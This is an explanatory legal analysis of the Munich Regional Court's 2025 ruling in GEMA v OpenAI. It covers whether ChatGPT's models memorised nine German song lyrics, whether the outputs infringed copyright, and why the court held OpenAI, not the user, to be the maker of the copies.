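# Who is responsible when ChatGPT reproduces song lyrics: operator liability and remedies in GEMA v OpenAI

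## What was the dispute, and what did the Munich court decide?

*GEMA v OpenAI* is a German copyright case about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. When asked for the lyrics of certain well-known German songs, ChatGPT displayed recognisable parts of them, and OpenAI had no licence for the lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I, case 42 O 14139/24) held two OpenAI companies liable for copyright infringement. The court found that the language models behind ChatGPT contained unlawful copies of the lyrics and that the chatbot's answers also infringed copyright.

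The harder question is who is responsible for lyrics in the chatbot's answers. A chatbot produces text only when somebody types a request (a prompt), and OpenAI argued that this person made any copy that appeared in the answer (the output). GEMA argued that the copy came from the operator, the company that runs the model and the chatbot. Here, the OpenAI group had also trained the model.

### The parties, the songs and the road to court

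GEMA is a collecting society that acts for composers, lyricists and music publishers, who entrust it with licensing rights in their works. When it announced the lawsuit, GEMA said it had around 100,000 members in Germany and presented the case as a model action to settle what AI providers owe to authors (GEMA, 2024).

The published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), omits the defendants' names, but GEMA's announcement identified them as OpenAI Ireland Ltd. and OpenAI, LLC. The Irish company has offered ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area since 14 December 2023. The US company offered it there from the launch on 30 November 2022 until then, and supplies the iPhone and iPad app in Germany. GEMA called the US company the group's parent, but the court treated the group's top company as a separate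 entity, which GEMA did not sue.

The case concerned nine lyrics by nine writers, whom the court listed in paragraph 5. Kristina Bach wrote "Atemlos", and Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer wrote "36 Grad". Herbert Grönemeyer wrote "Bochum" and "Männer", Reinhard Mey wrote "Über den Wolken", and Jan Vetter wrote "Junge". Rolf Zuckowski wrote the other three, which are children's songs: "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist".

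The case concerned two versions of OpenAI's model, 4 and 4o. OpenAI had already withdrawn model 4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, and it presented model 5 that August. According to Klos (2025), the two sides disagreed at the hearing over whether newer versions also infringe. The court made no finding about the newer versions.

In May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, GEMA's general meeting changed its standard contract so that the society could object to automated analysis of its members' works. On 19 December 2023, GEMA wrote to OpenAI's parent company and pointed to the objection on its website. In late 2024, it signed special agreements with the writers and publishers of the nine songs. These gave GEMA the exclusive right to use the lyrics in AI systems, from training through to outputs, and the writers also authorised it to sue over their personal rights. When OpenAI later challenged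 GEMA's standing to sue, the court relied on these agreements to reject the challenge.

GEMA's lawyers sent the two defendants a formal warning letter on 6 November 2024 and filed suit a week later. The hearing was on 29 September 2025. Presiding judge Elke Schwager spent more than an hour introducing the case, and Klos reported that the judges were already leaning towards GEMA on the main points. They gave judgment six weeks later.

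### How a language model produces text

A language model of this kind is a large network of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly a signal passes along it. To train the network, developers first break a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign each distinct token a number. Training software then adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. The software also gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token's meaning and its closeness to other tokens. The weights and vectors together are the model's parameters. Later, developers train the model on sample prompts paired with ideal answers, and human reviewers compare its outputs for qualities such as clarity and politeness.

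After training, the model generates text one token at a time. It breaks the prompt into tokens, runs them through the network and calculates a score for each possible next token. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the system always picks the most probable token, while at higher settings it draws at random, so that a token with a probability of 90 per cent is chosen about nine times in ten. The system adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole sequence through the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

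To reproduce a long passage word for word, the model has to draw the original token nearly every time. If that token had a 90 per cent chance at each draw, a run of 25 tokens would come out intact only about 7 times in 100. At 99.5 per cent, the run would come out intact about 88 times in 100. GEMA contended that the probabilities for the lyrics were often close to 100 per cent, so even a chatbot with built-in randomness would return them fairly consistently. OpenAI replied that no such probabilities exist in the model itself and that they arise only when it processes a user's prompt.

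In computer science, memorisation means that a model's parameters retain training text in a way that lets the model reproduce it. The court relied on several research papers on this point, including a 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues on extracting training data from language models. Researchers suspect that repetition in the training data is a main cause of memorisation. The lyrics of a hit song tend to appear on many websites and so enter the training data many times.

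OpenAI defined memorisation more narrowly, as only the fact that a model can generate something identical to a training text when it receives certain prompts. Others call that event regurgitation and use memorisation for the state of the model beforehand, a distinction that CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* also draws. The choice matters because, under OpenAI's definition, the model contains nothing that could be called a copy until a user enters a prompt.

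### Three phases and two rights

In paragraph 166 the court divided the process into three phases, following earlier legal writing and a 2024 ruling of the Hamburg Regional Court. Lecture slides by the law professor Achim Förster, Förster (2026), pair the phases with the court's results in much the same way as this table:

| Phase | What happens | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Software extracts texts and converts them into machine-readable form | The text and data mining exception can cover this copying |
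| Training | Software analyses the texts and sets the model's parameters | Memorised lyrics are copies, and the exception does not cover them |
| Use | Users type prompts and the chatbot shows outputs | The operator is liable where simple prompts bring out the lyrics |

Förster marks the first phase as permitted. The court said so in principle, but GEMA had not sued over that phase, and the result did not depend on it.

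GEMA relied on two rights. The first is reproduction, the right to copy a work in any form, which § 16 of the German Copyright Act and Article 2 of the EU's 2001 InfoSoc Directive reserve to the rightholder. German courts look for a physical fixation of the work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or through a device. Records and music files on a phone both count, as do partial and temporary copies.

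The other right is making available to the public, under § 19a of the German Act. Someone infringes it by letting the public access a work where and when they choose, for example by uploading it to a website without a licence, even if nobody ever accesses it. EU law treats this as one form of a wider right, communication to the public, under Article 3 of the same directive. A single output can involve both rights, since it leaves a copy in the memory of the user's device and also gives access to the text. The court had to consider them separately because different rules govern who is liable for each.

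### Copies inside the model

OpenAI's main defence on the training phase was that its models contain no lyrics. It said the parameters reflect patterns learned from the entire training data, and no identifiable set of them represents any one song. With every earlier technology, it argued, one could find a data record that represented the work, even if its fragments were scattered.

The court inferred from ChatGPT's output that its models contained the lyrics. Both sides accepted that the lyrics were in the training data. In GEMA's test chats, ChatGPT had returned them in recognisable form in reply to simple prompts, meaning short, open requests that supply none of the protected words. The lyrics were also too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

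Meese (2025) wrote in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that comparing the song with the output was enough, even without knowledge of the training data. That goes further than the judgment, which in paragraph 171 described the comparison as a method for cases where the training data are known and referred to statistical measures of the model's certainty for other cases. A claimant who cannot show that a work was in the training data would probably have more to prove than GEMA did.

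The court then held that memorisation is reproduction in the legal sense, mainly because Article 2 covers copies "in any form". An MP3 file is still a copy even though it discards part of the original sound data, and some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. The judges saw no reason to treat lyrics spread across a model's parameters differently, and they left open how memorisation works in detail. It was enough that the model could generate text recognisable as the lyrics, and that a person could read it on a screen by giving a chatbot a simple prompt.

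The Munich court also rejected the idea that a copy must be a distinct, separable item. Legal scholars had cited decisions of the EU's Court of Justice to support this requirement, including one that refused copyright protection to the taste of a spreadable cheese because nobody could identify it precisely and objectively. The Munich court answered that the cheese case concerned what counts as a work and did not narrow the meaning of a copy.

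Unlike an MP3 file, which sounds the same every time it is played, ChatGPT can vary its wording between attempts. OpenAI argued that a copy requires a defined, repeatable way of playing the work back. The court replied that EU law contains no such requirement and that, in any case, GEMA had obtained further outputs of all nine lyrics. The judges acknowledged that scholars were divided on the whole question before the ruling.

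OpenAI's fallback argument was the text and data mining exception. Section 44b of the German Copyright Act and Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allow anyone to copy works they can lawfully access for automated analysis to find patterns, trends and correlations, unless the rightholder has objected. OpenAI argued that lawmakers had AI training in mind when they wrote the exception, so it had to cover all the copies that training produces.

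LG München I accepted that copying works to assemble a training corpus can fall within the text and data mining exception, and that the German legislature had expressly mentioned machine learning. But it held that the exception does not extend to copies that remain in the finished model, because Article 4 covers copies made for text and data mining and these serve no further analysis. OpenAI had also described the return of training text as a "rare bug" and said that its models were not designed to produce it, which is hard to reconcile with copying for a permitted purpose.

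The court also gave a policy reason for refusing to extend the exception by analogy. The exception gives authors no payment because lawmakers assumed that extracting mere information from a work does not affect the author's interest in exploiting it. That assumption fails once the model can reproduce the work itself. The court went further in paragraph 209, stating that if the state of the art offers no way to prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Elsewhere, the judgment records that research has found no complete solution for stopping models from reproducing works in their outputs. Together, the two passages could affect training on many works besides the nine songs in this case.

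The court also rejected OpenAI's other defences on this point, holding that the companies did not qualify as research organisations under a separate exception, that the lyrics were not incidental to a larger work, and that putting lyrics online is not consent to AI training. Since the mining exception did not apply to the copies in the model, the court did not have to rule on whether GEMA's objection was valid.

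The court prohibited copies of the lyrics in the models and their appearance in outputs. Press reports tended to state the result more broadly. Klos summarised it as a duty to obtain a GEMA licence for training on the lyrics, and Music Week's *GEMA welcomes German court ruling on ChatGPT copyright case* described it similarly. The difference may be small in practice for OpenAI if it cannot train models on lyrics without the models memorising some of them.

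### The dispute over outputs and the result

OpenAI argued that each output was an original machine creation, so the usual tests for two authors independently writing the same thing should not apply. Because the court had found that the lyrics were already in the model, it concluded that the chatbot was reproducing memorised text and not creating anything independently.

GEMA argued that the OpenAI companies themselves made the copies in the outputs, because they had trained the models on the lyrics and had decisive influence over the content. It therefore rejected any comparison with a neutral recording service. It also argued that the companies made the lyrics available to the public, since users could obtain them directly from the chatbot.

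OpenAI answered that the user alone makes any copy, because the user's prompt determines the content and starts an automatic process. It denied making anything available, saying it stored no lyrics for users to retrieve. It also argued that the provider of a general-purpose tool should receive the kind of adjusted liability that courts had developed for search engines and platforms.

The court decided for GEMA on both rights, holding that the two companies had themselves reproduced the lyrics in the outputs and made them available to the public. It held that responsibility for the copies did not pass to users who typed simple prompts, though it might if a user's own detailed steering provoked the protected output. The court ordered the companies to stop and to disclose the extent of the use and their revenue, and it declared them liable for damages without fixing an amount. GEMA lost only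 its claim that ChatGPT had violated the writers' personality rights by naming them as authors of altered lyrics. The first-instance ruling is not final. An appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court was still pending when the music site laut.de published *KI-Urteil* (2026) on 31 July 2026.

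## Did ChatGPT's answers copy the protected lyrics?

To hold anyone liable for ChatGPT's answers, GEMA had to prove that the answers contained protected text and that this text came from the lyrics in the training data. Its evidence was a set of chats between its lawyers and ChatGPT. OpenAI objected to how the lawyers had obtained the answers and argued that most of the text in them was invented.

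### GEMA's test chats

GEMA submitted screenshots of one chat for each of the nine songs. The lawyers asked ChatGPT for the song's lyrics, the lyricist's name and the chorus, and then for the first and second verses (LG München I, paragraph 27). Apart from the title, their questions contained nothing from the song.

The lawyers used several accounts to test both the ordinary chatbot on model 4 and custom agents on model 4o. A custom agent is a version of ChatGPT that a paying user adapts with standing instructions. The lawyers gave these agents the role of an "expert in lyrics" and added a note that the chatbot knew all the lyrics that artists had written and could reproduce them correctly and completely.

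ChatGPT did not search the web in any of these chats, and the lawyers had switched that function off in the agents. With web search on, ChatGPT could have taken the lyrics from a website, so its answers would have proved little about the models.

A second batch of chats covered all nine songs again. In some, the lawyers sought the lyrics indirectly by asking for a song's guitar chords. They asked for the words only if the chatbot returned the chords alone.

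OpenAI replied that the lawyers had provoked the answers by trying their prompts several times and by giving the agents the role of lyrics experts, which made the model less neutral. It also argued that GEMA's own screenshots showed inconsistent results, and that nearly all the answers were hallucinations, meaning false or invented text, rather than faithful reproductions of anything in the training data.

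The judges agreed in paragraph 173 that a user can provoke an output, but they found it implausible that GEMA had done so with such simple questions. They contrasted these questions with an elaborate riddle that OpenAI had devised as an example of provocation. They did not separately address the expert role or the repeated attempts, although OpenAI had raised both.

The expert role is probably the weaker of the two points. Such an instruction may make a chatbot more likely to attempt a full lyric instead of declining or summarising, but it does not supply the words. If the model had retained nothing of the song, an agent with the same instructions could only have invented lyrics. The chats on model 4 also involved no agent, though the court did not record how the lawyers tested each of the nine songs.

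The repeated attempts would matter more if the lawyers had needed very many, but the judgment does not give the number. Even one long, exact passage in a hundred attempts would be hard to explain without memorisation. A low success rate would, however, suggest that ordinary users could not easily obtain the lyrics.

### From the answers back to the training data

GEMA argued that it had prima facie evidence, which in German civil procedure allows a court to presume a fact from the typical course of events until the other side casts doubt on it. GEMA said that if a system takes in a text and later returns the same text, one can normally assume that the system stored it. OpenAI denied that any such rule of experience exists for language models. The court did not need to settle this because it relied on § 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, under which judges weigh the evidence freely and decide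 whether it convinces them.

The court reasoned by elimination (paragraphs 168 to 175). It was undisputed that the models had processed the lyrics in training, and prompts that only named a song and asked for its parts could not have supplied the words. The court had also recorded among the facts that the chatbot did not fetch them from the web. Besides memorisation, the only remaining explanations were coincidence and the general statistical regularities of German. The court ruled out both because the lyrics were too long and complex, citing a paper on memorisation by Cooper and Grimmelmann.

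The simplicity of the prompts matters here only as evidence of where the lyrics came from. OpenAI had treated simple prompts as a condition for the text to appear, and the court corrected this in paragraph 171. The less a prompt contains, the less of the answer can have come from the user. A user who pasted in half a verse and asked for the rest might also get the original words back, but it would be harder to tell how much the model had contributed.

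The inconsistent results do not undermine this inference much, because an accurate reproduction in one chat still needs an explanation even if the system garbles the same song in the next. GEMA attributed the errors to randomness in choosing each token, which it said mainly affected the chatbot's opening and closing remarks. OpenAI denied that its technology has a separate stage after the model where such randomness enters. The court did not resolve this technical dispute and did not need to.

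The evidence is stronger for some songs than for others. The chat about "Über den Wolken" produced about 75 words in their original order, too many to match by chance. For "Männer", the court identified only four short lines as accurate, all with the same grammatical pattern and all beginning with the title word. The argument from length and complexity is therefore weaker for this song, but a coincidence is still very unlikely because the lines matched the opening of the song the lawyers had asked about.

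In paragraph 203, the court also stated that the lyrics had passed completely into the models' parameters. GEMA had claimed this too, and attributed the invented lines to randomness. But four accurate lines prove only that the model memorised those four lines. The second batch of chats may have contained more, but the court did not describe how much of each lyric they reproduced. The difference between the output and the court's finding probably does not affect liability, because copying a protected part of a work is enough and the court's order covers the lyrics "in whole or in part".

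The court relied on the same facts to reject OpenAI's argument that each output was an independent creation. Copyright law allows a person to write something that happens to match an existing work if they did not copy it. German lawyers call this a double creation (Doppelschöpfung).

GEMA answered that the training had caused the match, and the court agreed in paragraph 238. ChatGPT assembles each answer afresh, but training on these lyrics helped set the parameters that guide it, so the assembly is not independent of the lyrics.

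About three weeks later, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, took a similarly strict view of independent creation in two furniture disputes, *Mio* and *konektra*. According to its press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), the mere possibility of a similar creation does not defeat protection, and a court has to determine whether an independent creation actually exists. Showing that a model could in theory arrive at a chorus without having learned it would therefore not help OpenAI, whose models in this case had learned from the lyrics.

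### Real lines among invented ones

OpenAI also argued that even if a mostly hallucinated answer included some genuine lines, it might be different enough from the song to be lawful.

German law gives authors control over altered versions of their works as well as exact copies. Under § 23 of the Copyright Act, this control ends where the new version keeps a sufficient distance from the original. To decide whether ChatGPT's answers did so, the Munich court asked whether creative elements of the lyrics were still recognisable in them. It drew this test from earlier EU case law and from Advocate General Szpunar's May 2025 Opinion in *Mio* and *konektra*. An Advocate General is a member of the EU Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide. In paragraph 243 of its judgment, the Munich court adopted the view that the test depends on the details that personalise a work, not on the overall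 impression.

This choice of test largely decided whether the answers copied the lyrics. If the judges had compared overall impressions, several invented verses might have outweighed a few genuine lines. Under the test they applied, the genuine lines count by themselves, so surrounding them with invented text does not make the copying lawful.

ChatGPT's answers for five of the nine songs ("Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist") contained such large parts of the original lyrics that the court had no doubt they copied protected material. The other four answers mixed an accurate passage with invented material. For each of these, the court asked whether the accurate passage was creative enough to be protected by itself, and then whether it remained recognisable.

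ChatGPT returned the chorus of "36 Grad" word for word, 25 words by the court's count. The judges found creativity in the chorus's rhyming couplets, regular line length and repeated opening phrase, and in how the text turns summer heat into a pleasure and reverses a common saying about life. When the lawyers then asked for the first verse, ChatGPT invented one.

OpenAI argued that the court should judge each answer separately because the chorus and the verse came from different prompts. The court treated the chat as one output and held that the false verse did not hide the real chorus. Judging the answers separately would have helped OpenAI little anyway, because the first answer contained the complete chorus.

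The passage from "Männer" is the shortest. ChatGPT reproduced the first four lines of the opening verse, 15 words in all, and the rest of the answer contained hallucinations. The judgment identifies only those four lines as verbatim, but *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), published by the Swiss collecting society SUISA, gives "Männer" as an example of a song whose complete lyrics ChatGPT could output.

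"Über den Wolken" was a much clearer case. The chatbot returned the whole first verse and the chorus, 14 lines in total, before its output departed from the lyrics. The judges praised the verse, which describes an aircraft taking off, for its dense imagery of noise and movement. They read the song as being about freedom and a change of perspective, and only superficially about flying.

ChatGPT reproduced the chorus of "Es schneit", a children's song about snow, correctly except for the punctuation, but invented the verses. It repeated the chorus three times, with small differences in the spelling of one word. Although the vocabulary is very simple, the court based protection on how the writer had put the words together, citing the rhymes, the chant-like repetition and the combination of a winter scene with a call to come outside.

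### Are 15 words enough?

Neither EU nor German law sets a minimum number of words. The leading authority on short extracts is *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening*, a 2009 judgment of the EU Court of Justice. Infopaq, a Danish media monitoring company, scanned newspaper articles and searched them for keywords chosen by its customers. For each match, its software stored the keyword with the five words before it and the five after, and the company printed the 11-word extract.

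The EU Court held that copyright protects part of a work if that part expresses the author's creativity, which authors show through the choice, sequence and combination of words. Copyright does not protect single words, but it may protect part of a sentence. Storing and printing 11 words could therefore be a partial reproduction, but the Danish courts had to decide whether the particular extracts were creative. The EU Court added that Infopaq's process made infringement more likely because it produced many extracts, which together could reconstruct longer passages.

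So exceeding Infopaq's 11 words does not by itself make the 15 words of "Männer" protected. The comparison still favours GEMA because ChatGPT returned four complete lines from the start of a verse, with their sequence and combination intact. Infopaq's software cut its extracts mechanically around a keyword, regardless of where sentences began or ended. The example in the Infopaq judgment is a dry fragment about the expected sale of a telecommunications company.

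Protection for these 15 words can reasonably be disputed, since four of them are the song's title and each line is a short, plain statement about men. OpenAI had argued that the court could not simply assume that fragments like this qualified. In response, the judges wrote in paragraph 249 that they considered the parallel structure, the deliberately plain language and the contrast between outward strength and inner fragility creative. They also credited the text with a modern image of men that resists stereotypes.

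That last point is less persuasive, because copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Anyone may write a song about men who are tougher on the outside than on the inside. The better argument is that Grönemeyer selected these statements and arranged them in this order, with each line repeating the title before adding something new.

The EU Court ruled in *Mio* and *konektra* on 4 December 2025, too late for the Munich judges to consider, but the ruling can be used to check their method. According to the summary in IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), a court may not presume that an author's choices were creative, even where nothing technical dictated them, and must look for and identify the creative choices. The ruling concerned furniture, but the EU Court applies the same standard of originality to every kind of work.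 The Munich court did identify specific choices in each of the four passages, although it introduced each analysis with the same stock sentence about the author's personality.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely confirmed the infringement test that the Munich court had taken from the Advocate General. Creative elements must reappear recognisably, and neither the overall visual impression nor the degree of originality matters. If the four lines of "Männer" qualify as creative, their simplicity does not entitle others to copy more of them. The Court of Justice allowed judges assessing originality to consider how likely someone else was to create something similar independently. This might help OpenAI with such plain lines, but the court said the factor is not decisive.

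Commentators disagreed with parts of the ruling. *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, welcomed the reminder that even a relatively minor part of a work can be enough for infringement. It criticised the added requirement of recognisability, which the EU Court had taken from a music sampling case, because it is unclear who has to do the recognising. Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, raised the same objection. She pointed out that an interior designer, a lay person and an AI model trained on thousands of designs would recognise different things in a table, and she expected no more clarity for AI outputs.

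This uncertainty hardly matters for the four partial lyrics, because the accurate passages were verbatim or almost verbatim, as anyone who compared them with the originals would see. It would matter more if a chatbot had paraphrased a chorus or replaced every third word. A fan might then recognise the song when a judge who had never heard it would not, and the Munich judgment offers little guidance on whose view should prevail.

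Fifteen words can therefore be enough for protection under current EU law, and the court's finding on "Männer" is defensible. But it is the most vulnerable of the nine findings on appeal, because a higher court could find those four lines too ordinary to protect without changing its view of a full chorus or a 14-line passage.

### Quotation, pastiche, data mining and consent

Even a recognisable copy is lawful if an exception covers it or the rightholder has agreed to it. The copies in ChatGPT's answers were harder for OpenAI to defend than those in the models, because it had to justify showing the lyrics to users.

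The text and data mining exception did not apply because, as the court noted in paragraph 282, OpenAI had not explained how lyrics in a chat answer would serve automated analysis. The exception also does not permit making works available to the public. The research exception did not apply for the same reason it did not apply to the models.

OpenAI also invoked the right to quote under § 51 of the German Copyright Act. A quotation must serve a purpose, such as explaining a statement, defending an opinion or engaging intellectually with the work. The court held in paragraph 285 that language models structurally cannot pursue such a purpose, because they cannot engage with a work intellectually and nobody can establish what they intend.

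The court's reason for rejecting the quotation defence is broader than the case required. The lawyers had asked for lyrics and ChatGPT had supplied them, so there was apparently no argument or commentary for the lyrics to support, and that would have been enough to reject the defence. Taken literally, the court's reasoning would also rule out the defence when a user asks for an analysis of a song and the chatbot quotes one line to illustrate a point about its rhyme. One could argue that the user, or the company that designed the service, supplies the purpose of the quotation in such a case, but the court did not discuss that possibility.

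The court treated pastiche similarly. Section 51a permits the use of existing material for a pastiche, which the court read as requiring artistic engagement with the earlier work. The judges held that a model cannot do this because it has no personality to express. They added in paragraph 287 that GEMA's simple prompts had no artistic content either. This second reason might not apply to a user who writes an elaborate prompt for a genuine parody or homage, although the court did not say that such a user would succeed.

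OpenAI argued that the rightholders had consented, relying on a doctrine that Germany's Federal Court of Justice had developed for thumbnail images in search results. Under this doctrine, someone who puts a work online without restrictions may be accepting the uses that are customary there. OpenAI said that all nine lyrics had gone online with the rightholders' agreement and without technical safeguards, and that since 2018 rightholders had to expect developers to use such material to build large language models.

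GEMA disputed that the rightholders had agreed, and said it had granted no licences for online use of these lyrics. OpenAI had the burden of proof, but the court did not have to decide who was right. It held that AI training was not a customary use that rightholders had to expect. It also saw an important difference from thumbnails, because training can create copies that rightholders can no longer trace. And if posting a text online amounted to consent, lawmakers' limits on the data mining exception would lose their effect.

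For the outputs, the court added in paragraph 290 that no rightholder would expect a chatbot to reproduce a work in response to a simple prompt. OpenAI's position was weaker here than on training because its claim about practice since 2018 concerned collecting data to develop models. An author who tolerates that has not necessarily agreed to let the finished product reproduce the lyrics. Rightholders also could not be expected to foresee what OpenAI itself called a "rare bug".

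## Why did the court say that OpenAI, not the user, made the copies?

When ChatGPT displays a lyric, the user's phone or computer holds the text in working memory to show it on the screen. OpenAI also keeps it on its cloud servers as part of the chat history, so that registered users can reopen old chats. In paragraph 274, LG München I treated both copies as reproductions under § 16 of the German Copyright Act.

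One copy is on the user's hardware and the other is on OpenAI's. The court asked who made each copy, and OpenAI answered that the user always did.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI argued that the user makes the copy, because ChatGPT gives no answer until somebody types a prompt. The user chooses the song and which part to ask for, and sets off a process that then runs automatically. On OpenAI's account, the user is like a library visitor who photocopies a book. The visitor makes the copy, even though the library bought the machine and maintains it.

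OpenAI added that an operator cannot know in advance what its system will generate. The text is not settled until the model generates the last token. OpenAI also said the group had taken many measures to stop its models from returning training text. It is at least awkward to hold a company responsible for making a particular copy that it did not foresee and had tried to avoid.

Finally, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose tool like ChatGPT should have the same kind of adjusted liability as search engines and platforms. *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* (Feng, 2025) describes the German rules for hosting services, which store what their users upload. A host has no general duty to check uploads beforehand, but it becomes liable if it learns of a specific infringement and doesn't take technically feasible and economically reasonable steps to stop it.

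Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law-firm note from the day of the ruling, summarised OpenAI's position as holding the user responsible "as the creator". Paragraph 106 of the judgment uses the word *Hersteller*, or maker. The difference matters because a person can make a copy without creating anything, as the library visitor does.

OpenAI also described the user as directing a creative process, with the software as an aid. This fits poorly with its claim that each output was an original machine creation. A user who types only a song title chooses the song but contributes none of the lyrics.

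### Control over the act

The court took its legal rules from *Manhattan Bridge*, a 2024 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Under that decision, the maker of a copy is the person who technically brings about the physical fixation of the work. Liability for reproduction follows the criminal-law rules on perpetrators and participants. The EU's liability principles apply only where someone also infringes the right of communication to the public.

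In German criminal law, a perpetrator commits the offence, while a participant incites or helps someone else to commit it. One way to tell them apart is control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*), which belongs to the person who determines the course of events.

If the court had treated the user as the perpetrator, GEMA would have had to pursue OpenAI for assisting the user or for breaching a duty of care. Assistance requires intention, and Feng notes that hosts usually do not intend to help their users infringe. A duty-of-care claim would have raised the question of what OpenAI could reasonably have done, and when.

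The court found in paragraph 277 that the two OpenAI companies were perpetrators. They operated the models, whose developers had selected the lyrics and trained the models on them. The companies were also responsible for the models' architecture and the memorisation of the training data. In the court's view, this gave them control over the copying in the outputs.

The court then considered whether control had passed to the user, which it thought could happen when a user provokes an output. But GEMA's lawyers had typed only simple prompts, so the models had decisively influenced the answers and generated their specific content. Entering a prompt merely triggered the copying, so the user did not make the copies.

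The claim that OpenAI "selected" the lyrics is less firm than other steps, because they probably arrived with a vast quantity of other web text. OpenAI named Common Crawl, a large free collection of web data, as its main source, and said that the collection had no particular focus on protected works. Quite possibly nobody involved chose "Bochum" specifically. But a developer that takes in text indiscriminately still decides what its model learns from, and the user has no say in that.

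The judges also attributed the training to both defendants, as GEMA had done, without explaining what each company had contributed. The Irish company began offering ChatGPT only in December 2023, and its control over the models' architecture is less obvious than its control over the service.

The court defined the maker of a copy by technical criteria but then relied mainly on influence over the content. The technical criteria alone would have favoured GEMA, at least for the chat history, since OpenAI's systems calculate the text and store it on servers that OpenAI provides. But those criteria don't settle who made the copy, because German courts sometimes treat the user as the maker even when a provider's equipment does all the recording. ChatGPT differs from those services in where the protected content comes from.

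The judges did not directly answer the point about foreknowledge in this part of the judgment. One possible answer is to compare ChatGPT to a print-on-demand kiosk. The kiosk's owner does not know which book the next customer will order, but if the owner loaded the books into the machine, few people would say that the customer alone made the copy. OpenAI could reply that a kiosk is meant to print whole books, whereas its models return training text only by mistake. That is relevant to how blameworthy OpenAI was, but it does not make the user the source of the text.

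Operation, training and architecture are the same for every answer from a given version of ChatGPT, so they would support treating OpenAI as the one who made the copies even if a user had dictated half the song. In practice, therefore, the outcome depends on how much the prompt contributed to the protected text, and GEMA's prompts contributed only the titles.

The same chamber applied this reasoning again on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. To obtain the disputed recordings, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They submitted the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 times for each of four other songs. Suno objected that GEMA had produced the recordings itself.

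LG München I (2026) attributed the recordings to Suno because the company was responsible for the training data, the architecture and the training. The prompts left the musical result open, and repeating them unchanged did not steer it. The judges contrasted this with a user who keeps changing a prompt to push the output in a chosen direction. In their view, the number of attempts showed only that the same prompt does not always produce exactly the same infringement.

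These passages come from the court's analysis of US fair-use law, so they do not directly rule on the German control test. But they suggest how the chamber would have answered OpenAI's complaint that GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times. Repeating a prompt can show how often a model returns a protected work, but it does not change what the user asked for.

### Radio recorders and sales platforms

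The court compared ChatGPT with two other services to explain why OpenAI did more than provide equipment (paragraph 278). One was the internet radio recorder, which records music from online stations for its users. In *Internet-Radiorecorder II* (2024), the Federal Court of Justice treated the user of such a service as the maker of the recording. The Munich court read that case as one in which the provider merely supplied the equipment for a private copy, and said that OpenAI's models "are not recording devices".

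The two services are more alike than that short statement suggests. In both cases a person picks a song, gives a command and receives a copy from an automatic process that someone else runs. A recorder is even built to make copies, while OpenAI regards reproducing training text as a fault. If the user's choice and command were decisive, it would be hard to treat the two services differently.

A recorder copies whatever a radio station broadcasts, and its provider does not supply the songs. ChatGPT's lyrics, by contrast, came from a model that OpenAI operated and that its group had trained on those lyrics. GEMA made this argument when it called ChatGPT an information system with predetermined content, and the distinction holds on the facts of this case.

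The court's argument that OpenAI made the copies would be weaker if ChatGPT had searched the web and copied the lyrics from a website. The court found that OpenAI had control partly because it trained the models and the models memorised the lyrics, but neither fact would explain the source of lyrics copied from a website. OpenAI would still be running the search and generating the answer, so a court might reach the same result, but it would need different reasons. The Munich court did not have to consider this because ChatGPT had not searched the web in GEMA's test chats.

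The other comparison was with sales platforms. The Munich judges cited the *Manhattan Bridge* decision for the point that a sales platform is not responsible for the content of the offers on it. They considered OpenAI different because it had a decisive role in shaping what its models contain.

This contrast is easier to defend. An infringing offer usually comes from a seller who chose the picture or wrote the text, and the rightholder can sue that seller. With ChatGPT's version of "Männer", there is only a user who asked for the song. Feng, who favours treating AI providers much like hosts, concedes that the EU's statutory protection for hosts does not apply to them directly. That protection covers information that a user has provided and asked the host to store, which a model's output is not.

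The court addressed OpenAI's plea for an adjusted standard mainly when discussing making available. It held there that the additional EU criteria for intermediaries extend liability to people who are only indirectly involved, so they cannot release a direct infringer from liability.

### The alternative under EU law

Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive fully harmonises the reproduction right, so one could argue that EU law, rather than German criminal-law concepts, should also determine who has made a copy. The court considered this question in paragraph 279 but did not decide it, because it thought OpenAI would be liable under either approach.

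The Munich court relied on *Ocilion*, a 2023 ruling of the EU Court of Justice about an internet television service with an online recorder. The service could keep one recording of a programme and make it available to other customers who wanted it. According to the Munich judgment, the EU Court has so far considered who counts as making a copy only when deciding whether the private-copying exception applies. In *Ocilion*, it asked whether the provider was giving an indefinite number of recipients access to a copy of a protected work for commercial purposes.

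This approach considers the economic role of the service and the purpose of the exception, not only who triggered the copying or whose machine stored the data. The Munich court held that OpenAI was the maker of the copies on this approach as well, because it gave different users access to the lyrics in response to simple prompts and so produced copies on a considerable scale.

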